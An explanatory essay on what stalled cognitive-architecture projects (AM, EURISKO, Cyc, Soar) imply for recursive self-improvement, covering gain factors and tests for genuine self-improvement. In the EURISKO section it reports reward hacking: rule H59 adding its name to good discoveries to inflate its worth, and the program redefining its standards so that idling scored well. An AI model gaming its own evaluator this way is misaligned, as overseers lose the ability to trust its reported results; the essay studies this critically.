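# What the stagnation of cognitive architecture projects implies for recursive self-improvement

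## What the question is and which projects it concerns

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. From the 1970s on, some artificial intelligence projects aimed at this or something close to it. Their builders expected that a program would, past some point, learn, extend or rewrite itself with little human help, but no program did. The idea has now returned in a different form. AI companies use language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) to write code, run experiments and do part of the work of building the next model. People disagree about whether the earlier failures are evidence about how the current attempt will go.

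### The projects

Most of the earlier work was on cognitive architectures or knowledge bases. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processing mechanisms meant to support general intelligence once people add knowledge. Its designers decide how the system will store, retrieve and apply what it knows, and the same mechanisms must then handle tasks as different as algebra, air combat and casual conversation. A knowledge base is a large store of facts and rules in a formal language from which a program draws inferences. If it holds the rule that all birds have feathers and the fact that a robin is a bird, the program can conclude that a robin has feathers without anyone entering that fact.

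The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started two of the best-known projects. EURISKO, from around 1980, used heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing which step to try. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it stored these heuristics as objects in the programming language Lisp. This let EURISKO write, change and test them, including heuristics for writing other heuristics. Cyc, which Lenat began in 1984, is a knowledge base that paid staff filled by hand with everyday knowledge. Lenat expected it to grow large enough to begin teaching itself.

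John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the early 1980s as a single architecture for every kind of problem solving. Its learning mechanism, chunking, turns the reasoning that solved a subproblem into a new rule, which Soar can use next time instead of repeating the reasoning. John Anderson's ACT-R is a closely related architecture that simulates human memory and skill. Ben Goertzel and others launched OpenCog in 2008 as an open-source project to combine several methods of learning and reasoning around one shared store of knowledge. LessWrong's *Seed AI* lists OpenCog among the organisations trying to build an AI that rewrites its own code.

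The field is much larger than these names suggest. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that there were around three hundred cognitive architectures, at least a third of them active at the time. They examined 84 closely, all working programs with at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers, and counted 49 of those as active. A single update to a website or code repository within the previous year was enough to count as active, which is a low standard. But they also found more than 900 practical projects built with the 84, so the field was far from inactive.

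Cognitive architecture projects have stagnated only in the narrow sense that none of their systems came to improve itself without people. Many of the systems still run and are useful. Only a small number of the three hundred architectures explicitly pursued general intelligence, according to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, so most of them are not failed attempts at it. The few that did include Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog's design CogPrime. Others modelled a single faculty, such as attention or emotion, or did one job, such as inspecting surfaces. Perhaps a handful of projects bear on self-improvement, and the two that matter most to the argument, EURISKO and Cyc, are not strictly cognitive architectures.

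### From Good's machine to seed AI

The reason to expect more than a useful program goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In 1965, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would end up far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes his paragraph in full. In another passage, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

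Good left the repetition implicit, but Chalmers spelled out in *The Singularity* that each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. The argument still has gaps. J. S. Hall pointed out that a mind that can build its own equal is not necessarily able to improve without limit. Good also didn't say how large each improvement would be. Chalmers later named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Without it, each generation might improve on the last by smaller and smaller margins, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

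Good also began with a machine already beyond human ability, and none of the projects above had one. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system that starts with less ability. LessWrong defines a seed AI as a general AI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its source code without human intervention, probably starting from a minimal level of intelligence. In Yudkowsky's own, more guarded account, programmers make nearly all the improvements in the early stages, because a weak program understands too little of its own code to improve it much. Self-improvement follows from having built a fairly intelligent system and is not an easy way to build one. If a simple program rewrites itself for a while and then stalls, that is roughly what this account predicts, but it is a much worse result for anyone who hoped to start from almost nothing. The runaway version, in which the process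 speeds up until AI far exceeds human ability, got the nickname "foom" in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

### What there is to improve

A system can change what it knows, how it learns, or the process that builds its successor.

Changes to knowledge are the most common. Cyc gains a fact or Soar gains a rule, but the machinery that acquires facts and rules stays the same. Adding knowledge can still speed up learning, because knowing more makes it easier to find out more. Human culture has accelerated this way for thousands of years while human brains stayed roughly the same. Adding knowledge can also slow a system down. This happens in the utility problem, where searching through learned rules takes more time than the rules save.

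A change to the learning method is deeper because it affects everything the system learns afterwards. Examples include EURISKO's heuristics for writing heuristics and a program that finds a better procedure for training neural networks.

The process that builds a successor is wider still, and may involve a whole laboratory of people, machines and unfinished experiments rather than one program rewriting itself. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the work builds a new system or edits an old one. Yudkowsky likewise writes of an "agency" to include well-coordinated groups. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* extends the loop beyond software, to AI that designs better chips and to AI and robots that manufacture more of them.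 By these definitions, a company whose models help train the next model already has a recursive loop, though possibly a very weak one.

The three kinds of change are harder to tell apart with language models. Ren and colleagues sort changes by where they are made. Some alter the model's internal parameters, and others alter the harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a language model that make it work as an agent. A new line in the harness may add a stored fact or a new way of working, so the location of a change isn't enough to determine its kind.

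Every such loop has an improver, which proposes or makes changes, and an evaluator, the test or judge that determines which changes to keep. A person can fill either role. Lenat, for example, acted as an evaluator for EURISKO by removing its bad heuristics.

### The gain factor

How far a loop gets depends largely on its gain factor, k, which is the size of an improvement divided by the size of the one that made it possible. Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a machine can run and also makes the translated program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, someone can run it on its own code.

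Ordinarily this works once. The faster compiler has the same tricks as before, so a second pass gives the same output, only sooner. But suppose the possible speed-ups are so many that the compiler always runs out of time before it has tried them all. The first pass makes it 20% faster. It now gets 20% more done in the time allowed, so when it goes over the original code again it finds speed-ups worth 1.2 × 20% = 24%. The compiler that comes out of this pass finds 1.24 × 20% = 24.8%, and the next one 24.96%. Each pass adds a fifth of what the pass before it added, so k is 0.2, and the total is

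0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + ... = 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25.

The compiler never gets more than 25% faster than it was originally, however many times it recompiles itself. Even that limit is optimistic, because it assumes that doubling the search doubles the speed-up.

By the same formula, for any constant k below 1, a first gain of g leads to a total gain that levels off at g / (1 − k). At k = 1 every round adds as much as the last, and above 1 every round adds more. The totals below assume a first gain of 20 percentage points.

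| k | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 points | 25 points | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 130 | 199 | 200 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 1,000 | none |
| 1.1 | 319 | about 23,300 | none |

A loop with k = 0.9 fades out, but its total gain is ten times the first gain, so a loop that stalled may still have been useful. The early rounds are poor evidence of whether a loop will stall. After five rounds, the loops with k at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 have gained 82, 100 and 122 points, and a little noise in the measurements would hide which of them has a ceiling. When k is zero, the first gain is permanent but produces no further gains. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the hypothetical example of a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 coupon every year.

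The letter k comes from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, compares this with a k of 0.9994, at which the neutron count would have climbed for a while and then levelled off. The Chicago pile took as long as two minutes to double its output only because a small share of the neutrons came late. Yudkowsky notes that if the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether a loop keeps growing, but its speed in calendar time also depends on how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time.

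The analogy is loose, as Yudkowsky admits, because fissions are much alike, while nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. For an AI system, k is at best an average over different kinds of improvement. It can fall as the easy improvements run out, or rise when a new method makes more of them available. The value of k still matters greatly. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle" for k below 1, in which life goes on mostly as before, an "intelligence combustion" for k slightly above 1, in which economic growth speeds up gradually, and an intelligence explosion for k well above 1.

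### Five claims and one test

We can't infer k from a rising score. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one | Scores on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes, from a grader that does not share the evaluator's errors |
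| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | Scores on one fixed test for each version the loop kept |
| Repeatability | The loop yields gains again when someone restarts it | At least two independent reruns of the whole loop |
| Better improver | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test |
| Compounding | The gains in the improver themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

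Even the modest claim at the top is easy to get wrong. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps any change whose noisy test score beats the best so far. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if the errors are independent, it will keep about four on average, which raises the recorded score without improving the system.

A system can also satisfy the first three claims with an improver that never changes, which makes it useful but not recursive. The swap test therefore gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, and checks whether the later one improves the system more. Chen and colleagues use a small example to show why the common starting point is essential. Suppose systems A and B both score zero, and any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If the early improver worked on A and the late one on B, the late one would look better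 by 0.7 although the two are equally good. Different starting points can also hide real progress, because gains may shrink as the system nears the maximum score on its test even while the improver keeps getting better.

Yudkowsky's compiler meets every criterion on the same list except compounding. It is faster than the original, it gets faster with each pass, and anyone who reruns the process should get the same result. It also passes the swap test, since on the same source code with the same time limit, the original compiler finds a 20% speed-up and its successor finds 24%. But the gains don't compound, because the speed-up it finds rises by 4 percentage points, then by 0.8, then by 0.16. A system can therefore meet a reasonable definition of self-improvement and still be certain to stall.

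### Two readings of the record

First, the failure of EURISKO, Cyc, Soar and OpenCog to take off might be evidence about self-improvement itself. Improvements may get harder to find faster than any improver gets better at finding them, so that k ends up below 1 whatever the system is made of. Language models should then stall too, though at a higher level, and the old projects were an early warning of this.

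The stall might instead be evidence about these designs, which relied on rules in formal languages, on knowledge that people entered by hand and, in EURISKO's case, on the inventor to discard bad results. If such features caused the stall, k was low because the improver was poor, and k has to be measured again for a system with a different improver.

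## AM and its successor EURISKO, which wrote some of its own rules

Of the projects introduced above, EURISKO came closest to improving its own method of improvement. Lenat built it because his earlier program, AM, had made a remarkable start in elementary mathematics and then stopped producing good ideas. AM could discover new concepts but not new heuristics, and Lenat hoped that a program that could discover both would keep making progress.

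### How AM worked

*AM*, Lenat's doctoral thesis at Stanford (1976), describes a program that began with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, but none for number or proof. It stored each concept in a frame, a record with about 25 kinds of named slot, including the concept's definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Most slots were empty at the start, and all AM did was repeatedly choose one and try to fill it in.

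About 250 heuristics guided this work. AM kept an agenda, a list of tasks such as "find examples of equal sets", each with reasons for doing it. It chose the task with the best supporting reasons and ran the heuristics that applied to the concept involved. A heuristic could fill a slot, add a task to the agenda or define a new concept with its own empty slots. The number of possible tasks therefore grew quickly, and the heuristics had to rule out most of the new directions they suggested.

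AM got from sets to prime numbers in a handful of steps. It looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was to loosen any test that fails ten times as often as it succeeds, and one looser version of "equal" was "has the same length as". AM then used a procedure called CANONIZE. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains that this procedure turned any two lists of the same length into identical lists by replacing every element with the symbol T. A list of Ts records only how many there are, and Lenat named this concept "Numbers". Union then led to addition, and addition to multiplication. Another heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led from multiplication to divisors. A third was to look at whatever gives extreme results, which led to the primes, the numbers with the fewest divisors.

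AM went on to conjecture that every number has a unique set of prime factors. It didn't prove anything, and according to Lenat, it found nothing on its own that mathematicians didn't already know. But it had started without the concept of numbers, so this was considerable progress.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on an interview with Lenat, reports that after AM had made about 200 discoveries, its share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. It started defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat attributed the decline to AM working on arithmetic with heuristics he had written for sets. He tested this by adding some new heuristics, but the share of good concepts rose only slightly. This is weak support for his explanation, though a few well-chosen heuristics might have raised the share more.

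### Why changes to heuristics usually failed

The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too. A rule for generalising concepts that works on "equality" might also work on another rule. Lenat began trying this in 1976, but "time after time, the results were terrible."

In *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the new program, Lenat concluded that AM had benefited from a lucky fit between mathematics and Lisp, the language AM was written in. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp test. The test for a "set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM was searching through short Lisp programs, many of which happen to express useful mathematics. Even in mathematics, the fit got worse as AM went on, because its definitions grew from a couple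 of lines to half a page and small changes to them were less likely to yield anything useful.

From the start, heuristics were hard to improve through small changes. Each had an IF slot and a THEN slot, and some of these slots held more than a page of code. A small change to that much code usually breaks it or makes it pointless.

Lenat addressed this problem in EURISKO with a new language for writing heuristics, which split IF and THEN into dozens of narrower slots. For instance, many rules printed a message near the end of their run, so he moved the printing code into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old operations for combining and altering code began to produce good rules again. EURISKO could also propose new kinds of slot, and on average it gained one for every seven heuristics it found.

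Lenat came to think that a suitable representation was even more necessary than new heuristics. If he was right, the most important improvement to EURISKO's ability to improve itself was its representation, which came mainly from Lenat over about six years of work.

### Rules that acted on rules

Each concept or heuristic record in EURISKO had a slot for its creator and a worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with experience and influenced what the program would use next. Johnson writes that every creator slot at first contained Lenat's name, but more and more came to hold the name of the heuristic that had produced the record. EURISKO could then credit a useful discovery to the heuristic that led to it.

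In one case, EURISKO generalised a heuristic called H12 because it had another rule for generalising anything that had often succeeded. It changed an AND to an OR in H12's quick check of whether it might be relevant. The altered rule passed this check much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in an IF slot. Most of the new rules were probably wrong or too sweeping, so the program gave each only some chance of being followed. It kept records of how they did, and two became permanent.

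This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, because a failed change to one rule altered how EURISKO would change other rules. Deeper changes also took longer to evaluate. Lenat estimated that testing a rule took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, since the program might have to produce and test a dozen concepts before it could judge the rule.

### The Traveller fleet

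EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players in its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship had about 50 parameters, such as its armour, fuel and weapons. The battles needed little tactical skill, so fleet design mostly decided who won. Lenat entered the rules by hand as 146 concepts and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, much like those most human players would bring.

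EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions and listed the differences between winner and loser. It used these differences to write several general rules, each of which would have predicted the winner, and checked the rules against its records of past battles. If more than one rule fit the records, it designed new fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them.

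The first changes were random, but patterns gradually emerged, such as that more ships and smaller ships were better. EURISKO's most general rule was that the right choice in almost every design decision is nearly, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100. Their agility was 2, just above the minimum, and they carried one of each type of small weapon instead of none or many. Seventy-five were of a single type, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles.

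A typical opponent had about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. In the first exchange of fire, EURISKO's side would lose about 15 ships and the opponent about 5, which left 81 against 15. The next exchange left 70 against 11, and two more left 46 against 1, though most opponents resigned long before that.

EURISKO's fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the game's rules, and a new fleet won in 1982. EURISKO's "nearly extreme" rule still applied and quickly led to a ship with almost no defence, which was key to the second fleet. According to Johnson, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if EURISKO entered and won again, so Lenat withdrew it.

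Much of what EURISKO found was loopholes. In the game, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat didn't mind, since his goal was to win the tournament, but such findings had little use outside it. A human player came second in 1981 with a similar, less extreme fleet, so a person could have come up with the design.

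EURISKO spent about 1,300 hours of computing on the fleets, running on a Xerox Lisp machine. Lenat checked the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run, which makes roughly a hundred inspections. He removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. Sometimes he caught errors in design rules that EURISKO would have taken far too long to correct. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 in his own favour and added that "neither party could have won alone."

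The division is a guess, but it came from the person best placed to make it, and he had good reason to promote his program. Nobody knows how good the fleet would have been if he had not intervened, or whether the program would have got stuck on a bad rule in the first week.

### Results in other fields

Lenat applied EURISKO to several other subjects, with mixed results.

| Field | What EURISKO produced | Limits |
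|---|---|---|
| Set theory and number theory | About 200 interesting concepts out of 1,000 considered in 500 hours, including 11 heuristics and 7 kinds of slot | No powerful new heuristic specific to either field |
| Three-dimensional circuits | A compact device that computes two logical functions at once | About one interesting device per 500 plausible candidates, and some ten times the computing that the fleets took |
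| Simulated evolution | Fast progress when learned rules guided the mutations, and almost none with random mutations | No known biological basis for such rules |
| Go | General game strategies adapted to Go | A level of play that was "never very high" |
| Lisp programming | The discovery of a speed bug in the Lisp system, and a few improvements to EURISKO's own code | Mostly useless or harmful changes |

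The mathematics result counts against the idea that AM stalled for lack of heuristics, because EURISKO could write new heuristics and still found none that were both powerful and specific to mathematics. Lenat suggested that too many great minds had already explored the field, or that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly.

EURISKO did best at Traveller and circuit design, which few people had explored and which it could simulate. According to *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), simulation was so important because in most sciences a program would have to wait for a person to carry out the experiments it proposed. In a simulation, the program can run its own experiments, but it can never learn more than the simulation contains. With a simulator of Newton's physics, it might rediscover Newton's laws but never relativity. A self-improvement loop that uses a simulator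 as its evaluator is therefore limited by that simulator, however good its improver becomes.

EURISKO seems to have come near that ceiling in Traveller. During one run it created a separate agenda for the game. The agenda shrank as EURISKO ran out of things to try, and days later the program merged it back into the general agenda for games. The 1983 paper doesn't track EURISKO's hit rate over time, so it has no figures to compare with AM's fall from 62.5% to under 10%.

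### Changes to its own code

Lenat also stored EURISKO's control procedure as a set of records so that the program could rewrite it. The procedure was a set of nested loops that chose a topic, then a task, then a rule, and reviewed what had happened. In the 1983 paper, Lenat reports that letting EURISKO rewrite the procedure "has always resulted in bugs", because the program understood too little about programming and how learning works. The records were still useful for other things, such as spotting infinite loops and rules that ran too slowly.

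Smaller edits did a little better. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO correctly conjectured that EQ is a special case of EQUAL, and swapped one for the other in parts of its own code. Switching to EQUAL was mostly useless and switching to EQ mostly caused bugs, but occasionally a change helped. At another point, the program discovered a class of basic Lisp objects and overwrote parts of them, destroying the environment it was running in.

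Lenat's explanation was that a large program has thousands of delicately balanced parts, so a random change is far more likely to break it than to improve it. EURISKO succeeded only with functions that people had already broken into small slots, each with a clear purpose and format. Only about half of its own functions had records of any kind. It generated edits through simple operations such as substitution and deletion, whereas current systems use language models. This gives some support to the second reading of the record, that k was low because the improver was poor.

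### The rule that took the credit

One of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, close to the maximum. Lenat was excited but couldn't see why the rule was so valuable. After watching it run, he found that whenever a conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

EURISKO raised the worth of any rule whose name was attached to good discoveries, so a rule could gain worth by adding its own name, even if it had contributed nothing. H59 could do this without understanding what it was doing. The flaw was in the evaluator, and Lenat found it hard to correct because EURISKO's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally put a small core of code out of reach of the rest of the system.

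The core stopped the false credit, but it also prevented EURISKO from rewriting all of itself. Some part of the evaluator had to stay fixed, and a person had to decide which part. Lenat later recalled nights when EURISKO had changed its standards so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries. Doing nothing then scored very well, so the program did nothing until morning. He added another rule that it couldn't modify. EURISKO also wrote a heuristic that condemned all machine-written heuristics, but by luck this heuristic was among the first it deleted.

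### The dispute over why AM worked

Meanwhile, other researchers had started to ask what had made AM successful. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's thesis on AM as a case study of a wider problem. In their view, researchers were building impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas in them. They argued that AM's techniques were obscure, which made it a poor base for further research.

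In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown replied that many of the objections were misreadings, or came from condensing Lisp code into short English phrases. They accepted that the thesis contained some real inconsistencies and that Lenat should have provided the code. Their more important concession concerned the small functions AM used to test, for example, whether two concepts were similar or whether something happened "not often". Lenat had thought these too trivial to describe, but he and Brown now recognised that they contained a good deal of knowledge about how to explore mathematics. Some of AM's ability therefore came from outside the heuristics that Lenat had credited in his thesis.

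Accounts differ even on how AM discovered prime numbers. Lenat's thesis credits the heuristic about extreme cases. Haase, who reimplemented parts of AM and EURISKO, attributes it to a rule that looked for overlaps between concepts, after AM found that some factorisations were also pairs.

In *Lenat's AM program*, a post to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) counted three explanations Lenat had given for AM's success and failure. Lenat's thesis attributed the success to AM's heuristics and the failure to a lack of new ones. His paper with Brown emphasised the fit between Lisp and mathematics. A 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum said that such programs needed a large share of everyday human knowledge. Nobody had tested any of these explanations properly. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) kept to the third, which was also his reason for building Cyc. He wrote that programs such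 as EURISKO didn't keep going because they knew so little, and that a learner that knows little learns slowly.

Dietterich suspected that the explanation was simpler. Perhaps AM's operations for creating concepts led to so much interesting mathematics that almost any search would have found some. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had already provided a little evidence for this by applying a set of operations by brute force and rediscovering addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more. If Dietterich was right, AM stalled when it had used up the interesting concepts near its starting point, and better heuristics would mostly have made it use them up sooner.

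Haase looked for the cause in particular rules. CANONIZE, the rule that gave AM its numbers, worked only once because it could recognise only a few simple differences between lists, and the lists of Ts it produced had no structure it could use. Haase concluded that a discovery program stalls unless it can feed the concepts it forms back into the process that formed them. CANONIZE made one very large gain but could not build on it, so its k was zero.

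Haase tried to meet this requirement with his own program, CYRANO. Instead of AM's lists of Ts, it formed classes, such as the class of all five-element lists, which later steps could sort into further classes. But Haase's 1987 paper describes a program still under construction, which had not yet shown how to discard bad concepts. His explanation of the stall is the most specific of those offered, but CYRANO had not yet tested it.

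### What a fair test would require

For decades, hardly anyone else could investigate, because Lenat never released EURISKO's code and later said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, a programmer searched for file names that Lenat had printed in his thesis and found the files in an archive from Stanford. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame) explains that they were password-protected until Lenat's death. Another programmer soon got EURISKO running with almost no changes, and *EURISKO* (seveno4) gives instructions for running it on a modern computer. The files date from Lenat's time at Stanford, but the version that designed the fleets ran on Xerox machines, so the two versions may differ.

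The evidence that EURISKO became a better improver comes mostly from the second tournament, in 1982. The organisers announced the final rules only a week or so beforehand. Lenat told Johnson that in 1981 this wouldn't have been enough time for the program to settle on a winning design. In 1982 it was enough, apparently because the general heuristics from 1981 still held. Comparing the two years is only a little like a swap test, because the rules differed and Lenat had another year's experience of which heuristics to remove. Nobody gave the 1982 rules to a copy of EURISKO without the heuristics it had learned.

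That comparison would be the most useful one to run now, with nobody pruning the results overnight. Running an ordinary search program on the same simulator for the same 1,300 hours would also help show how much the heuristics contributed. Without such tests, the evidence is a single system that its author supervised throughout and nobody ran under controls. EURISKO shows that a program could write some useful rules for itself in the early 1980s, and that it could also corrupt its own scoring. It gives no estimate of k, so we can't tell from it whether the loop stalled because of EURISKO's design or because self-improvement generally does.

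## Cyc and the prediction that it would begin to teach itself

Lenat intended Cyc to have the knowledge he thought EURISKO had lacked. He planned for people to enter common sense by hand for about a decade. Cyc would then have enough knowledge to learn by reading, and once it had learned what people had already written, it would run experiments to find out more.

### The knowledge pump

The plan was meant to get around a circular problem. A program needs everyday knowledge before it can read, yet reading is the obvious way to get that knowledge. To show why the knowledge is needed, Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, compares a sentence in which police arrest demonstrators because "they" feared violence with one in which "they" advocated it. The grammar is identical, but anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators can tell who "they" are each time. Lenat thought machine learning had the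 same problem, because learning happens at the edge of what one already knows. His solution was for people to write the first million or so statements themselves, which he called priming the pump.

The statements had to be ones that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* how the staff found these statements by looking for places where a writer had relied on the reader's common sense. If a writer says that a horse went into a barn "while its head was still wet", the reader has to know that horses have heads and barns don't to understand what "its" refers to.

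Lenat also expected each new fact to make the next one easier to add. In *CYC*, the paper that set out the original plan, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote, "The more we know, the more we can learn". A person could add an entry by copying a similar one and changing whatever was different, instead of typing it from scratch. A system with a few hundred entries seldom contains a close match, but the chance of finding one rises as the system grows.

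Later, Cyc would do some of the editing itself by analogy. Suppose it stored an analogy between medicine and warfare, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. If it also had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy, it could propose a medical version and make most of the substitutions without help.

All of this requires Cyc only to know more, not to change its own code. Lenat predicted both that the human work needed per fact would fall as the knowledge base grew and that it would eventually reach zero. The first could be true without the second. If the time per fact halves, the same staff can enter twice as many facts, but Cyc still learns nothing without them.

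### Forty years of predictions

Liu's archival history of the project, *Cyc* (2025), collects the dates by which Lenat expected the system to know enough to begin teaching itself.

| Year | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff would encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, in about 150 person-years | The team turned to the common sense that articles leave out, and a rewrite around 1990 undid some of the work |
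| 1990 | Cyc, with about a million assertions, would reach the threshold by 1995 | By 1995 the team had re-entered about a million assertions in a new formal language |
| 1995 | Cyc would begin learning by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2006 its translations from English were right about half the time |
| 2001 | Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007 and know everything people know by 2011 | It had about 15 million in 2015 |
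| 2015–16 | The pump was 95% primed, and Cyc was essentially done | In 2023 people still checked every new axiom by hand |

The 2016 statement came as a company called Lucid began selling Cyc to businesses. Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). He said most of what remained to add was specific to particular fields, such as finance or oncology.

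The size of the threshold changed as well as the date. Lenat's 1995 paper gives the original critical mass as a million axioms. A 1991 magazine report that Liu quotes put the break-even point at about 10 million facts. The 1990 report implied 100 million to 500 million assertions, since it counted Cyc's million assertions as 0.1% of common sense and said the pump needed 10% to 50%. Cyc passed one million in the 1990s and 10 million by 2015, but did not start teaching itself at either point. With a range this wide, Lenat could always explain a missed date by saying that Cyc needed more knowledge.

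Lenat was more cautious about the project as a whole than these dates suggest. In 1995 he recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success". By Liu's count, Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years, about thirteen times the labour that the 1985 plan had allowed for its first two stages.

### Whether new facts became cheaper

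If Lenat was right about rising returns, adding a fact should have taken less work as Cyc grew, even if it always took some. Nobody has published a consistent record of how fast Cyc gained knowledge, by hand or by machine, as the knowledge base got larger. Only scattered figures exist, most of which Liu gathered from talks, interviews and papers.

Around 1990, the team estimated that each rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to work it out and test it. Between 2004 and 2008, intelligence specialists with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour into a version of Cyc about terrorism. The two rates can't be compared, because the earlier one was for general rules about the world, while the specialists were filling in forms with facts, such as when a group was founded.

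Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. This sevenfold fall might reflect rising returns, although the 1985 plan relied on costs falling from the late 1980s. Liu suggests two more mundane explanations, that a company's written business rules are easier to formalise than common sense and that costs fall with practice in most industries.

The estimates are also doubtful. Liu reports a total cost of $60 million by 2002 and about 1.5 million assertions in 2001, or about $40 per assertion. Cycorp, the company Lenat founded in the mid-1990s to continue the project, puts the spending at $100 million in the first decade alone.

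The number of assertions in Cyc is a poor measure of its knowledge. Lenat called the exact number a red herring, because one general assertion can replace a huge number of specific ones. For example, Cyc had a rule that people in one occupation are rarely in another, which saved the staff from entering a million rules like "surgeons are rarely masons". A team that got better at finding general rules might add fewer assertions each year and still add more knowledge.

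There is better evidence that Cyc's knowledge helped the people entering more of it. Lenat and Marcus describe a tool that used the existing knowledge base to help staff generalise new entries, for example from "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Another tool warned when a new assertion seemed to contradict an old one. So the first half of Lenat's mechanism worked to some extent, but nobody measured how much time it saved.

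The evidence on machine reading is just as limited. In 1994 the team reported that Cyc could work out the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006 a system that combined several parsers with checks by Cyc produced translations that human reviewers judged correct about half the time. The most encouraging result came in 2009, when researchers enlarged the common-sense knowledge in a research version of Cyc by 30%. Simple text-matching programs proposed new facts and Cyc screened them. This is close to the loop Lenat had in mind, in which stored knowledge helps to judge new knowledge. But we can't tell from one batch whether the larger knowledge base made the next one easier.

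### Why Cyc did not learn by reading

The most direct obstacle was language. To learn from a sentence, Cyc had to translate it into CycL, its formal language, which required resolving every ambiguity. Translating CycL into English was fairly easy, because templates could turn each formula into a stiff but readable sentence. Liu found only four published examples of Cyc translating English into CycL, all simple, such as "Bill Clinton sleeps." Lenat expected parsing to improve as Cyc learned more, but Lenat and Marcus conceded in 2023 that Cyc still understood language less well than ChatGPT did. Liu suspects that much of what a sentence conveys can't be put into a formal language at all, in which case adding more facts would never have solved the problem.

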